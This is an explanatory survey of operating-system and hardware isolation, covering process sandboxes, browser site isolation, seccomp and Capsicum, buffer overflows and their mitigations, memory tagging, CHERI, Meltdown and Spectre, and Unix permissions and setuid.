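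A sandbox is a restricted environment for running a program. It can be a process with few rights, a container or a virtual machine. If it is a process, a kernel flaw can still expose the whole computer, but only if the sandboxed program can make the system call that contains the flaw. Many sandboxes therefore block system calls that their programs don't need.

### Personal computers lose the boundary

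Early personal computers had almost none of this protection. The Intel 8088 processor in IBM's 1981 PC had no privileged mode and no way to limit a program's memory, so MS-DOS could not enforce a boundary. Many programs bypassed DOS and wrote directly to the screen's memory because it was faster. The PC had one user and usually ran one program at a time, much like a batch machine, so the missing boundary seemed to matter little.

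Apple's Macintosh followed in 1984. Its processor did have a privileged mode, but Apple ran applications in that mode too, and they all shared the same memory. Once people began keeping several applications open, a fault in one could crash the others and the operating system.

Intel's 80386 processor gave PCs paging in 1985, but by then customers owned a lot of software written to have unrestricted access to the machine. Windows 95 compromised by giving each new 32-bit program its own memory while letting all of them write to a large region that held shared system code and data. Older 16-bit Windows programs still shared memory with one another, and the file system did not record who could read a file. Windows 98 kept this design.

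Microsoft released Windows NT, which fully separated processes, in 1993, but it needed more memory than most home computers had and could not run many DOS programs that controlled the hardware directly. Home users got the NT kernel with Windows XP in 2001, twenty years after the first IBM PC. Apple released the Unix-based Mac OS X the same year. It ran old Macintosh applications together inside one process, where they could crash each other but not the rest of the system.

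These systems restored a boundary that time-sharing designers had built to protect users from each other. That boundary did little for the sole user of a personal computer, because every program ran with that user's rights. Jonathan Anderson (2017), in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, argues that people now need finer control than traditional Unix offers, such as being able to share a single contact.

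### Browsers split into processes

Web browsers ran into this problem because they run programs written by strangers. Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, trace the usual design, in which everything runs in one process, to NCSA Mosaic in 1993. This design relied on application-level trust, since the user's files were safe from a malicious page only as long as the browser's own code had no serious mistakes. A flaw in the image decoder could let the page's author read those files or install software.

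Google released Chromium, the open-source basis of its Chrome browser, in 2008. Its developers conceded in *A new approach to browser security* (2008) that perfect code was almost impossible in a project of that size. They moved the riskiest work, such as interpreting pages, decoding images and running scripts, into sandboxed renderer processes that could not open the user's files. A separate browser process handled the network, stored passwords and interacted with the operating system.

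The split affects even small tasks. To show a website's icon, the browser process downloads the image and passes it to a renderer, which decodes it and returns a plain grid of pixels. If a malformed icon exploits a flaw in the decoder, the attacker gains control of only the renderer. When a user uploads a file, the browser process shows a file picker and lets the renderer upload only the file the user chose.

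Barth and colleagues estimated the benefit of Chromium's sandbox from 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008. Of the 54 that let an attacker run any code, 38 were in parts that Chromium sandboxed and 11 were in parts it ran in the browser process. Eight of those 11 came from passing unchecked input to system calls, which further sandboxing would not have prevented. The figures show where other browsers' flaws would have fallen in Chromium's design, but they don't measure how well the sandbox withstood attack. The three researchers worked for Google at the time.

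Chromium had to work with existing websites, so its developers left two large gaps. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox by default, with all the user's rights. Pages from different sites could also share a renderer, and an attacker who took control of it could obtain the user's cookies and saved passwords for every site.

### One process per site

Closing the second gap took another ten years. A single web page often contains frames from other sites, such as advertisements and videos, and browser code depended on all of a page's frames being in the same memory. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google changed this, which took almost 450,000 lines of code.

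Under site isolation, each renderer process handles documents from only one site. If a page from a.com contains a frame from b.com, the two run in separate processes. Each process keeps a stand-in for the other's frame, and messages between the frames pass through the browser process. When a renderer requests a cookie or password, the browser process checks the request against the site it has assigned to that renderer. An attacker who controls a renderer can send requests that name a different site, but can't change the assignment.

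Google had started its site isolation project to contain flaws in renderers. The Spectre attacks of 2018 made it urgent, because they let a script read other data in its own process without exploiting any flaw in the browser. Chrome 67, released the same year, turned on site isolation for all sites on desktop computers, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

In October 2018, Reis and colleagues compared equal groups of Chrome users on Windows with and without site isolation. Site isolation raised the median number of renderers from 4.4 to 6.2 and total memory use by 9 to 13 per cent. Pages took at most 2.25 per cent longer overall to first show content. Going back or forward to a recently visited page was slower, taking 227 milliseconds instead of 177 at the 25th percentile, where pages loaded quickly. Users and website owners reported around 20 bugs, most of which Google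 fixed.

There is less direct evidence of the security benefit. In the six months before the release, Google received nine reports of flaws that let one site read another's data. It received two in the six months after. These numbers are small, and researchers may have switched to other kinds of flaw. The design also leaves some data exposed, because a page can still load images from other sites into its own renderer, and 14 of the reported bugs let attackers steal images or other media this way.

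Phones had less memory to spare, so Chrome 77 for Android isolated only sites where users log in. Mozilla began rolling out site isolation in Firefox in May 2021, as The Hacker News (2021) reported.

### Phones isolate apps from the start

Android and Apple's App Store both reached the public in 2008 and isolated third-party apps from the start. Unix had used user IDs to separate people. Android's *Application Sandbox* explains that Android instead gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. If Ann installs a game and a banking app, the kernel treats them as two different users, so the check that keeps her editor out of Ben's salary file also keeps the game out of the banking app's data.

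On the iPhone, each app from an outside developer has its own home directory, and Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that an app can reach information outside that directory only through services the system provides. Apps on both systems therefore can't freely open each other's files the way desktop programs can.

Later versions of Android added more layers of isolation. According to Android's documentation, version 5.0 introduced mandatory rules to separate apps from the system. These rules put all apps from outside developers in one category, so Android still relied mainly on user IDs to keep apps apart from one another.

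The delay in adopting isolation seems to have depended partly on how much existing software it would break. Android and the App Store had almost no existing software to support. The dates in the table are for first releases, and many people kept using older versions for years.

| Platform | Time without the boundary | What forced the change | Cost in speed or compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing mainframes | Little or none, though early protection was partial | Several users' programs shared one memory | Extra hardware, and slow calls between rings on the GE-645 |
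| PCs | 1981 to 1993 for Windows NT, and to 2001 for home users | Crashes, and the needs of business networks | More memory, and some DOS programs stopped working |
| Macintosh | 1984 to 2001 | Crashes that spread between applications | Old applications had to run in a compatibility environment |
| Browsers: protecting the computer from web pages | 1993 to 2008 for Chromium | Pages that exploited browser flaws, and crashes | Plug-ins stayed outside the sandbox |
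| Browsers: protecting sites from each other | 1993 to 2018 for Chrome on desktops | Theft of data between sites, and Spectre | 9 to 13 per cent more memory, and slightly slower pages |
| Android and iPhone apps | None | Phones ran apps from many outside developers | Apps can't freely open each other's files |

### Seccomp: filtering system calls

A Linux feature called seccomp lets a process give up system calls. The original version, from 2005, allowed only four calls, which let a process read and write files it already had open, return from handling a signal, and exit. Few programs could work within these limits. An early Chromium sandbox for Linux needed 11,301 lines of code to work within them, much of it to pass other calls to a trusted part of the program.

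Since Linux 3.5, released in 2012, a process can choose its own rules for system calls by giving the kernel a short program called a filter. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the kernel runs the filter before carrying out each system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, and its result determines whether the kernel allows the call, returns an error, kills the process, or takes one of a few other actions. The process can add more filters but can't remove any, and every process it starts inherits them.

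Suppose an image decoder receives a file that another process has already opened. The decoder's filter might allow it only to read, write, request memory and exit. If a malformed image lets an attacker take control of the decoder, the attacker can't open another file or connect to the network, because the kernel kills the process as soon as it tries.

To install a filter, an ordinary process must also give up the ability to gain extra rights from programs it starts. Otherwise, Ann could install a filter and then start a program that runs with an administrator's rights. If her filter blocked the call the program uses to drop those rights, the program might keep running with them.

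A system call filter can't check which file a process is opening, because it receives the memory address of the file's name but can't read the name stored there. Even if it could, another thread (a part of the program running at the same time) might change the name between the filter's check and the kernel's use of it. So a filter can block all attempts to open files, but it can't allow only those in one directory. The kernel documentation warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for building one.

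Filters also keep no record of earlier calls. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that starts containers, which has to install the filter before it uses the "exec" call to start the application. The filter must therefore allow "exec", and the application can keep using it for as long as the container runs, even if it never needs to start another program. Jia and colleagues built filters that can count calls, but Linux developers did not adopt their change.

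Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026), in *SysComb*, measured how much seccomp slows programs down. One of the simplest system calls took 166 nanoseconds without a filter and 217 with one. Sending the call to a separate monitoring process through an older mechanism, ptrace, took about 12,000. In tests of nine servers, seccomp increased the time within which 90 per cent of requests were answered by between 0.1 per cent, for the web server Nginx, and 10 per cent, for another, Lighttpd. Earlier tests in *Draco* found greater slowdowns, with average running times up by 14 per cent on larger benchmarks and 25 per cent on small ones.

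Rossi and colleagues also looked at 17 system calls that attackers often use after taking control of a program. Using one filter per server blocked these calls in 56 per cent of cases across the nine servers. The rest stayed open because the servers used them at some point. Switching to a stricter filter once a server had started handling requests raised the figure to 73 per cent. They built the filters by recording which calls each server made during its own tests. Because these tests covered only 79 per cent of the code on average, a filter could block a call that a rarely used feature needs.

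### Capsicum: restricting access to particular objects

Capsicum, which FreeBSD has included since version 9.0 in 2012, can restrict a process to particular files. A process enters "capability mode" with a single system call, and neither it nor any process it starts can leave. From then on, it can't open a file by its full path, signal another process by its number or connect to a network address. It has to work with the file descriptors it already holds or another process gives it.

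File descriptors can serve as capabilities, unforgeable tokens that name an object and grant rights to it. Ordinary Unix descriptors grant more than most programs need. For example, a process with a read-only descriptor may still be able to change the file's permissions. Capsicum lets a program attach a list of allowed actions, chosen from about 60, to a descriptor. A process can make a copy of the descriptor with fewer rights but can't add rights. The kernel checks the list in the one function that turns descriptor numbers into files, so a programmer who adds a system call can't easily miss the check.

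A capability can also cover a directory. If descriptor 4 stands for the directory "/lib", a process can use it to open "libc.so.7" there but not "../etc/passwd", where the two dots mean the directory above. Capsicum rejects every path that contains two dots, even one that would stay inside "/lib", because two sandboxed processes working together could otherwise move directories during the lookup and escape.

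Watson and colleagues tried this on tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic and had a history of flaws in the code that interprets it. Because tcpdump opens most of what it needs at the start, two extra lines of code put it in capability mode before it read any traffic. It could still read what the user typed at the terminal until the researchers restricted the descriptor for that input. It also stopped translating network addresses into names, because the library that did this tried to open its settings file only when first used, and by then capability mode blocked it.

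Moving the compression code of the program gzip into a sandbox added 409 lines of code, an increase of about 16 per cent. The new version at first ran faster than the original because the researchers had forgotten to pass the user's chosen compression level to the sandbox, so it was using the wrong algorithm.

Using a capability added about 0.06 microseconds to each operation tested, which slowed the most affected call by 10 per cent. Starting gzip in a sandbox added 2.37 milliseconds regardless of file size, and for files of about 512 kilobytes the total times with and without the sandbox were within 5 per cent of each other.

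Chromium's sandbox took about 100 lines of code with Capsicum, compared with 22,350 on Windows, where most of the code passed blocked requests to a trusted process. This comparison favours Capsicum, because Google had already divided Chromium into processes that exchanged messages. Watson and colleagues considered dividing programs in this way the largest remaining problem. A programmer has to decide where to divide a program, make the parts communicate, and find out whether the division improves security.

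## Memory boundaries inside a program

Process isolation keeps Ann's program out of the memory of Ben's program, but it doesn't protect Ben's program from its own bugs. Suppose Ben runs a staff directory that receives a name over the network and sends back a telephone extension. The program runs with Ben's rights, so it could also open his salary file. If Ann finds an input that makes the program execute her instructions, they run inside Ben's process. When they try to open the salary file, the kernel checks Ben's rights and opens it, so Ann gets the salaries even though the kernel has applied the policy correctly.

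### Buffer overflows

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data. In a buffer overflow, the program writes more data than the buffer holds, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory. C, the language of Unix and much other system software, normally leaves length checks to the programmer.

The stack holds a routine's variables and its return address, which is where the processor continues when the routine ends. On most machines the return address lies above the variables. In this simplified example, a routine in Ben's program sets aside 16 bytes for a name and copies in whatever input arrives.

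| Memory locations | Intended contents | After 8 bytes of input | After 24 bytes of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1015 | The name | The name, with room to spare | The first 16 bytes |
| 1016 to 1023 | The return address | Unchanged | The last 8 bytes |
| 1024 onwards | The caller's variables | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If the long input is an accident, the processor jumps to a meaningless address and the program usually crashes. But Ann can choose the last eight bytes, which become the new return address. In the classic attack, her input also contains instructions, and she makes the return address point to them. The page table doesn't stop the overflow because Ben's process is allowed to write to every location in the example.

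Anderson's 1972 report described how a user could overwrite parts of an operating system that failed to check addresses. An overflow first had widespread effects on 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet. One of its targets was "finger", a service that reported who was logged in to a machine. On VAX computers running the Berkeley version of Unix, finger set aside 512 bytes for a request and did not check the length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the overflow made the service start a command interpreter that ran the worm's commands.

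The Morris worm also spread by guessing passwords, using a debugging option in a mail program, and moving between machines that accepted each other's logins. It deleted nothing, but copies piled up until many machines were too slow to use. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet, was a guess.

### Why Multics had almost no overflows

In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell revisited their evaluation of Multics and found essentially no buffer overflows in its published history of security problems. They partly credited PL/I, the language most of Multics was written in. A C program finds the end of a piece of text by searching for a zero byte. In PL/I, every piece of text has a maximum length, and the compiled code cuts off anything beyond it when copying text. PL/I programmers also needed fewer pointers, the variables that hold memory addresses.

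The hardware helped in three ways. Multics marked data as not executable, so the processor would not run instructions that arrived as input. Karger and Schell considered this the most important of the three. An address past the end of a segment caused a fault instead of reaching the next segment. The stack grew upwards, so an overflow ran into unused space rather than the routine's own return address. This last protection was incomplete, because when a routine passes its buffer to a second routine to fill, the second routine's return address sits above the buffer, where an overflow can reach it.

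These features made overflows much less likely but not impossible. Few attackers had access to a Multics machine, so its clean record is partly due to a lack of testing. Still, the x86 processors of 2002 had segments that could have provided some of the same protection, but most operating systems did not use them.

### No-execute memory and code reuse

Paging on early x86 processors had no separate permission for running a page's contents as code. AMD added one in 2003 and Intel in 2004, and Microsoft used it in Windows XP Service Pack 2, also in 2004. With this permission, the operating system can mark the stack as non-executable, so the processor faults if a changed return address points there. By default, desktop Windows applied this protection only to its own components, because it would have broken some older applications and programs that generate code as they run.

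Attackers responded by using code already present. Ben's program comes with a library of standard routines, including one that starts other programs, and the library's pages have to be executable. In 1997 the security researcher known as Solar Designer published an attack that pointed a return address at such a routine. Ten years later Hovav Shacham showed that an attacker could join short fragments of existing code, each ending in a return instruction. A large library contains enough of these fragments for an attacker to carry out any computation without adding new code.

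### Address randomisation

An attacker who reuses code has to know where it is in memory. With address randomisation, the operating system loads the program, its libraries and its stack at unpredictable locations. The PaX project released a version for Linux in 2001, and Windows Vista brought it to most PC users from 2007.

Address randomization is more effective when there are more possible locations. On 32-bit Linux, PaX placed a library at one of 65,536 locations. Shacham and colleagues showed in 2004 that they could find the right one in a web server in about 216 seconds on average, because each wrong guess crashed only a copy of the server and the next copy had the same layout. A 64-bit machine has far more locations, which makes guessing impractical. But the system usually moves a whole library as one block, so an attacker who learns a single address in the library through a separate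 flaw can work out the rest.

### Control-flow integrity

Control-flow integrity, proposed by Martín Abadi and colleagues in 2005, restricts where a program can jump. The compiler works out which destinations each jump could have in a correct run and adds a check before the jump. For returns, the system can keep a second, protected copy of the return addresses, called a shadow stack, and stop the program if the two copies differ. Intel has built shadow stacks into processors since 2020. Apple's A12 chip, released in 2018, instead attaches a cryptographic signature to an address and checks it before use.

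The checks can be loose, since a compiler often can't narrow a jump down to one destination. An attacker can also avoid them with a data-only attack, which changes the program's data without redirecting its jumps. If Ben's program keeps a variable recording whether the caller is an administrator, an overflow that changes this variable can give Ann an administrator's access while the program follows a path its author intended.

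No-execute memory, randomisation and control-flow integrity let the faulty write happen and limit what an attacker can do with it. To prevent the write, either the programming language or the hardware has to enforce the bounds of each buffer.

### The share of flaws that are memory errors

In 2019 Microsoft reported that memory errors caused about 70 per cent of the flaws it fixed each year, and in 2020 the Chromium project reported about the same share of its serious flaws. The Android Open Source Project says memory errors have consistently been the largest source of Android vulnerabilities since the first release. Besides overflows, these errors include "use-after-free", in which a program frees a block of memory but keeps using an old pointer to it, even though the block may by then hold something else.

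Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024 (Google, 2024). Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported that the share had dropped below 20 per cent for the first time. Google also found that the number of memory errors was falling, so the smaller share was not just the result of other kinds of flaw becoming more common. It attributes the change mainly to writing new code in memory-safe languages.

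A memory-safe language rules out these errors in ordinary code. In Rust, for example, the compiled program checks an array position against the array's length, and the compiler rejects code that could use a block of memory after freeing it. The compiler therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base, as it was on the Burroughs B5000.

Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust in 2025. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in that code, an overflow in an image decoder, and fixed it before release. Vander Stoep compares this rate, 0.2 per million lines, with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, since one flaw is a very small sample and people have had longer to find errors in the older code. Even if the true rate were 50 times higher, it would still be a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

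About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer can do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly. A mistake there can still corrupt memory. The larger limitation is that so much C and C++ code is already in use, and rewriting it would take years. Hardware can protect some of that code without a rewrite.

### Memory tagging

Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, published its Memory Tagging Extension in 2019. It resembles System/360's storage keys but applies to much smaller blocks of memory, with a four-bit tag for each 16 bytes. Each pointer holds the matching tag in its spare bits, so one program can use many different tags.

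When a program asks for memory, the memory allocator chooses a tag, say 5, and attaches it to both the block and the pointer. It gives the neighbouring block a different tag, say 9. If the program tries to write past the end of its block into the neighbouring one, the hardware detects that the tags don't match and blocks the write. When the program frees the block, the allocator changes the block's tag so that old pointers to it no longer match.

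A four-bit tag has only 16 possible values, so a pointer that strays to a random block may match its tag by chance. An attacker who can discover the tags can match them deliberately. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* criticises two other features of Arm's original design. The hardware did not check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, and one mode reported errors only after a delay, which gave an attacker time to act. Apple worked with Arm on a revised version, published in 2022.

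In September 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, where it protects the kernel and more than 70 other system processes by default. It checks the revised tags immediately and uses allocators that keep different types of data on separate pages, so the tags only have to separate small blocks that share a page. Apple also frequently re-seeds the generator that picks the tags and protects the stored tags even from a compromised kernel. Apple has since extended the system to Macs with M5 or later processors.

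Apple says it devoted an extraordinary amount of chip area, processor speed and memory to the new system, but that users see minimal effect on performance. Its own attack team tried to adapt real spyware attacks to the system and could not rebuild any of them. The system still misses some errors, such as overflows within a single block of memory, because the whole block has the same tag. For example, if a block contains a name followed by an account number, the name can overflow into the account number without being detected.

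In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced the first public attack on the macOS kernel to succeed on an M5 with the protection switched on. Its researchers started with ordinary user access and gained full control of the machine through a data-only attack that combined two flaws. They had a working version six days after finding the flaws, with help from the AI model Mythos Preview. Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*.

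The attack began with a program already running on the Mac, whereas spyware has to get onto a phone first. But WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that in October Calif also demonstrated a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions, on an iPhone 18 Pro. Apple designed the system to make attacks much harder, not impossible. A small team's success within a week is evidence that the difficulty rose less than Apple hoped, at least for a team with expert staff and a strong AI model.

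### CHERI: pointers that carry their own limits

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, stores the limits on memory access in the pointer itself. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) describes how CHERI replaces each 64-bit pointer with 128 bits plus one validity bit. The 128 bits hold the address, the bounds, the object type and the permissions, such as whether the program may write to that memory.

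In the earlier example, the pointer to the name would carry the bounds 1000 to 1015. The copy would fail at location 1016, before it reached the return address. Ann could still crash Ben's program with a long name, but she could not take it over this way.

The program can create a CHERI pointer with narrower bounds or fewer permissions from one it already has, but it can't widen the bounds or add permissions. If it overwrites part of a pointer with ordinary data, the hardware clears the validity bit and the pointer stops working. CHERI pointers are therefore capabilities in the same sense as Capsicum's descriptors, except that they refer to memory instead of files. Unlike memory tags, they don't depend on a secret that an attacker could guess or steal.

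Arm (2022) cited studies of past flaws which estimated that CHERI would have mitigated about two-thirds of memory vulnerabilities. Programmers have to recompile existing C and C++ code and make small changes to it. Arm said the slowdown was generally 0 to 5 per cent, but the CHERI project's *Initial results* (CTSRD-CHERI) gives a measured average of 28 per cent for a standard set of programs on Arm's Morello research chip. Changing how the compiler handled jumps reduced this to 15 per cent on the same hardware. Two corrections to the processor design brought it down to 7.4 and then 5.7 per cent.

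According to CTSRD-CHERI's *Essential overheads*, most of the unavoidable overhead comes from the wider pointers. Fewer of them fit in the processor's fast memory, which slows programs that store many pointers. Programs that mostly copy text or numbers hardly slow down.

Bounds alone don't stop use-after-free, because an old pointer still has valid bounds. One solution is to hold back freed memory until the system has searched for old pointers to it and disabled them. *CHERI-D* (2026) instead marks blocks and pointers with an identifier, so searches are rarely needed. On a prototype, it increased the average running time of a set of standard programs by 1.6 per cent, compared with 13.3 and 5.8 per cent for two earlier methods. In a test with the database SQLite, however, it added 6 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for one of those methods.

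Phone and PC makers have not adopted CHERI. Microsoft (2022) wrote that nobody wants to adapt software for a processor that isn't on sale, or to sell a processor that has no software. The British government helped pay for Morello to break this deadlock.

Small devices such as sensors and industrial controllers may be an easier place to start, since their makers often supply all the software. Microsoft Research designed a version called CHERIoT for them. In March 2026, CHERIoT Platform's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first such chip, a controller made by SCI Semiconductor that runs at up to 250 megahertz. The firm raised £5 million in September to increase production, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026).

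### Meltdown and Spectre

In January 2018 researchers from Google, Graz University of Technology and elsewhere disclosed two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that could read protected memory even when every permission was set correctly. Both exploit the way fast processors carry on with later instructions before a check or a slow read from memory has finished. If those instructions should not have run, the processor discards their results, but any data they touched may remain in the cache, a small fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. A program can learn what is in the cache by timing its reads, which makes the cache a covert channel, a path for information that the designers never intended.

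In Meltdown, Ann's program tries to read a byte of the kernel's memory. The page table forbids this, but on affected processors, mostly Intel's, the next instructions can use the byte before the processor blocks the read. If the byte is 83, they read entry 83 of a 256-entry table in Ann's own memory. The processor then discards the results of these instructions, but entry 83 stays in the cache. Ann's program times a read of each entry and learns the byte from the number of the fastest one.

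Spectre exploits a processor's predictions about which branch a program will take. Suppose Ben's directory program checks that a requested position is below 100 before it reads an array. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the next one will pass too, and starts reading before the comparison finishes. If Ann then asks for position 5,000, the processor briefly reads far outside the array. Ben's check is correct and the program never returns the value, but the cache can reveal it. Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm.

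Operating systems countered Meltdown by removing most of the kernel from a program's page table while the program runs. The processor then has to switch tables on every system call, so the slowdown depends on how often a program calls the kernel. Brendan Gregg, an engineer at Netflix, expected the company's servers to slow by 0.1 to 6 per cent before tuning. Later processors prevent Meltdown in hardware.

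Spectre has been harder to fix, because modern processors get much of their speed from predicting ahead. Apple considers general defences against Spectre's first variant impractical because they use too much processor time. The attack can also expose memory tags, so Apple added a narrower defence that uses almost no extra processor time. Apple estimates that, with this defence, an attacker would typically need 25 or more suitable pieces of code to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. Browser makers turned to site isolation.

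New processor families can have the same weakness. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers from the CISPA Helmholtz Center and KU Leuven made all the major Spectre variants work on chips with the newer RISC-V instruction set. Existing software defences do not transfer directly to these chips. On one chip, the researchers read the Linux kernel's memory at 338 bytes a second. At that speed, reading a megabyte would take more than 50 minutes, but reading a 32-byte encryption key would take about a tenth of a second.

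## Operating-system permissions: access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

Memory boundaries protect the kernel's record of who may read Ben's salary file. The kernel can organise that record in different ways, and the choice affects how easily Ben can withdraw a permission, lend it to a program or find out who has it.

### The access matrix

Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes permissions with an access matrix, a table of subjects and objects much like the one Anderson used a year later. Lampson called the subjects "domains" because two programs that Ann runs may need different rights, and therefore separate rows. In this small example, each person has one row.

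| | Salaries | Phone list | Ann's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | none | read | owner, read, write |
| Ben | owner, read, write | read | none |
| Cara | read | owner, read, write | none |

The matrix also contains the rights to change it. Because Ben has "owner" in the salaries column, he can add "read" to Ann's cell there. A right can carry a "copy flag", which lets its holder pass it on. If Cara's right to read the salaries has no flag, she can't give it to Ann. Lampson added the flag because otherwise nobody could stop an untested program from giving its access away. Most systems let owners take rights back, but Lampson considered it an open question whether they should.

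### Storing the matrix by column or by row

In practice, most cells in an access matrix are empty. A machine with 1,000 users and a million files would have a billion cells, so the kernel stores only the non-empty ones.

An access control list is one column of the matrix, and the kernel keeps it with the object. The salary file's list is "Ben: owner, read, write; Cara: read". A capability list is one row, and the kernel keeps it with the subject. Cara's list is "salaries: read; phone list: owner, read, write", and each entry is a capability. Her program can't write to this list. The program refers to a capability by its position in the list, as *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts* explains.

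Capabilities must be unforgeable, and access lists need unforgeable identities. Lampson illustrated the second requirement with a process numbered 6389 that sends the message "31, 45, 9". The system adds the sender's number, which the sender can't change, and the recipient gets "6389, 31, 45, 9". The recipient can then safely look up 6389 in an access list. Other processes may know the number, but they can't send messages under it.

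Access lists make it easier to revoke a right than capabilities do. Ben deletes Cara's entry, and the next time she tries to open the file, the kernel refuses. If Cara holds a capability, her program may have given copies to other programs, and Ben would have to find them all. *Protection of Information*, a summary of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, describes revoking capabilities and controlling their spread as really hard. Ben can give Cara a capability for an intermediary that forwards her requests to the file, but he has to set this up before he gives her access. If he later switches off the intermediary, every copy of her capability stops working.

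Capabilities make it easier to delegate. If Cara wants a program to print the salaries file, she can pass it a single capability to read that file. Under access lists, a program she starts normally runs in her name and gets all the access in her row, which is how a doctored editor could damage all of Ann's files. To give the program less access, someone would have to create a separate identity for it, and Ben would have to add that identity to the file's access list.

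Access lists and capability lists suit different audits. An access list shows directly who can read the salaries, but to find out what Cara can reach, perhaps because she is leaving the firm, an auditor has to search the list of every object. With capability lists, the auditor can look up Cara's access in her own list but has to search every user's list to find out who can read the salaries.

Many systems combine the two methods, and Lampson gave opening a file as the usual case. The kernel checks the access list once, then gives the process a capability, such as a Unix file descriptor, for later reads and writes. This is why Ann's editor can keep reading a file it opened before Ben withdrew her permission.

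### Unix permissions

Dennis Ritchie and Ken Thompson developed Unix at Bell Laboratories from about 1969. Ritchie (1977), in *On the Security of UNIX*, admitted that they had not designed it with security in mind in any realistic sense. Unix reduces each file's access list to three entries, for its owner, its group and all other users. According to Toomey (2008), in *Early UNIX file permission oddity*, the first published description of Unix, from 1974, had no entry for groups. A recollection in *Who's behind the UNIX filesystem permission* traces groups to discussions in the Unix laboratory about how to support joint projects.

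Each entry has three bits, for reading, writing and executing. Users usually write the three bits as one digit, adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. In mode 640, the owner's digit is 6, or 4 plus 2, so the owner may read and write. The group's digit is 4, so its members may only read. Everyone else's digit is 0, so they have no access.

Suppose Ben owns the salary file, its mode is 640, and its group is "payroll", which includes Cara but not Ann. When a process tries to open the file, the kernel chooses one of the mode's digits as follows.

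1. If the process's user ID matches the file's owner, the kernel uses the first digit.
2. If not, but the process belongs to the file's group, the kernel uses the second digit.
3. If neither matches, the kernel uses the third digit.

Ben's process matches at step 1 and can read and write. Cara's matches at step 2, so the kernel lets it read but not write. Ann's reaches step 3, so the kernel refuses both reads and writes.

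The kernel uses the first match, even if a later one would allow more. If Ben changed the mode to 040, Cara could still read the file but Ben could not, even if he also belonged to payroll. As the owner, he could change the mode back.

Directories use the same bits with different meanings. Write permission on a directory allows a user to create and delete files in it. If Ann can write to the directory that contains the salary file, she can delete the file and put a forged one in its place, even though the file's mode is 640. Execute permission allows a user to look up a name in the directory. Someone with execute but not read permission can open a file whose name they already know, but can't list the directory's contents.

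None of these restrictions apply to the super-user, an administrator's account also known as root. Ritchie called the idea of a super-user a "blemish on any protection scheme". He also said that nearly all Unix commands had traditionally created files that everyone could read and write. By 1977, users could set a mask that removed chosen permissions from every new file.

Three entries are often too few. If Ben wants Ann and Cara to read the file, but not the rest of payroll, an administrator has to create a new group for them. Windows NT and many later versions of Unix therefore also offer full access lists.

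### Setuid and the password file

Unix traditionally kept all users' encrypted passwords in one file. The kernel controls access to whole files, not to single lines. Ann would need write access to the password file to change her own password, but that access would also let her replace Ben's password with one she knew.

Ritchie's solution was to give program files an extra bit, called set-user-ID or setuid. A program with this bit set runs with the rights of the file's owner instead of those of the person who starts it. The program "passwd" has the bit set and is owned by root. When Ann runs passwd, the kernel changes the process's "effective" user ID to root's, so the program can write to the password file. The kernel also keeps Ann's ID as the "real" user ID, which passwd uses to find her line in the file and change only that line.

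Ordinary users can set the bit on their own programs too. *Protection of data file contents* (Ritchie, 1979), the patent for setuid, gives the example of a program that lets each user read their own entry in a private file of computer usage. Ben could use setuid in the same way for his salaries, as he could use a ring 3 program on Multics.

The kernel enforces the rule that only root may write to the password file, but the system must trust an application, passwd, to enforce the rule that Ann may change only her own line. A mistake in passwd's code can do great damage, because passwd runs with root's rights over the whole machine.

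Such mistakes are easy to make, because the attacker starts the program and controls much of what it receives. Ritchie described an attack on an old version of the "mail" program, which ran as root so that it could deliver messages into protected directories. Ann wrote a line that would give her a root account if it were in the password file, made a link called ".mail" to that file, and mailed the line to the link. The program, running as root, added the line to the password file, and Ann could then log in as root.

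In *How To Write a Setuid Program*, Bishop (1987) counted setuid programs among the hardest to write, because they deliberately break Unix's built-in protection scheme. The system calls for changing user IDs made the work harder. In *Setuid Demystified*, Chen, Wagner and Dean (2002) found these calls poorly designed, badly documented and widely misused, and blamed them for many vulnerabilities.

In *Practical Techniques to Obviate Setuid-to-Root Binaries* (2014), Jain, Tsai and colleagues studied the 28 most common setuid programs owned by root on two versions of Linux. One of them, mount, attaches disks to the file tree and was on 99.99 per cent of the more than 2.5 million machines surveyed. An attacker who exploited a flaw in mount might be able to change root's password, although users need the program only for tasks such as attaching a USB stick.

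Linux divides root's rights into about 36 "capabilities" so that a program can have only some of them. Despite the name, these are not tokens for particular objects. They also remain very broad. Changing a password required six of them, and one covered more than 38 per cent of the places where the kernel checked for such rights.

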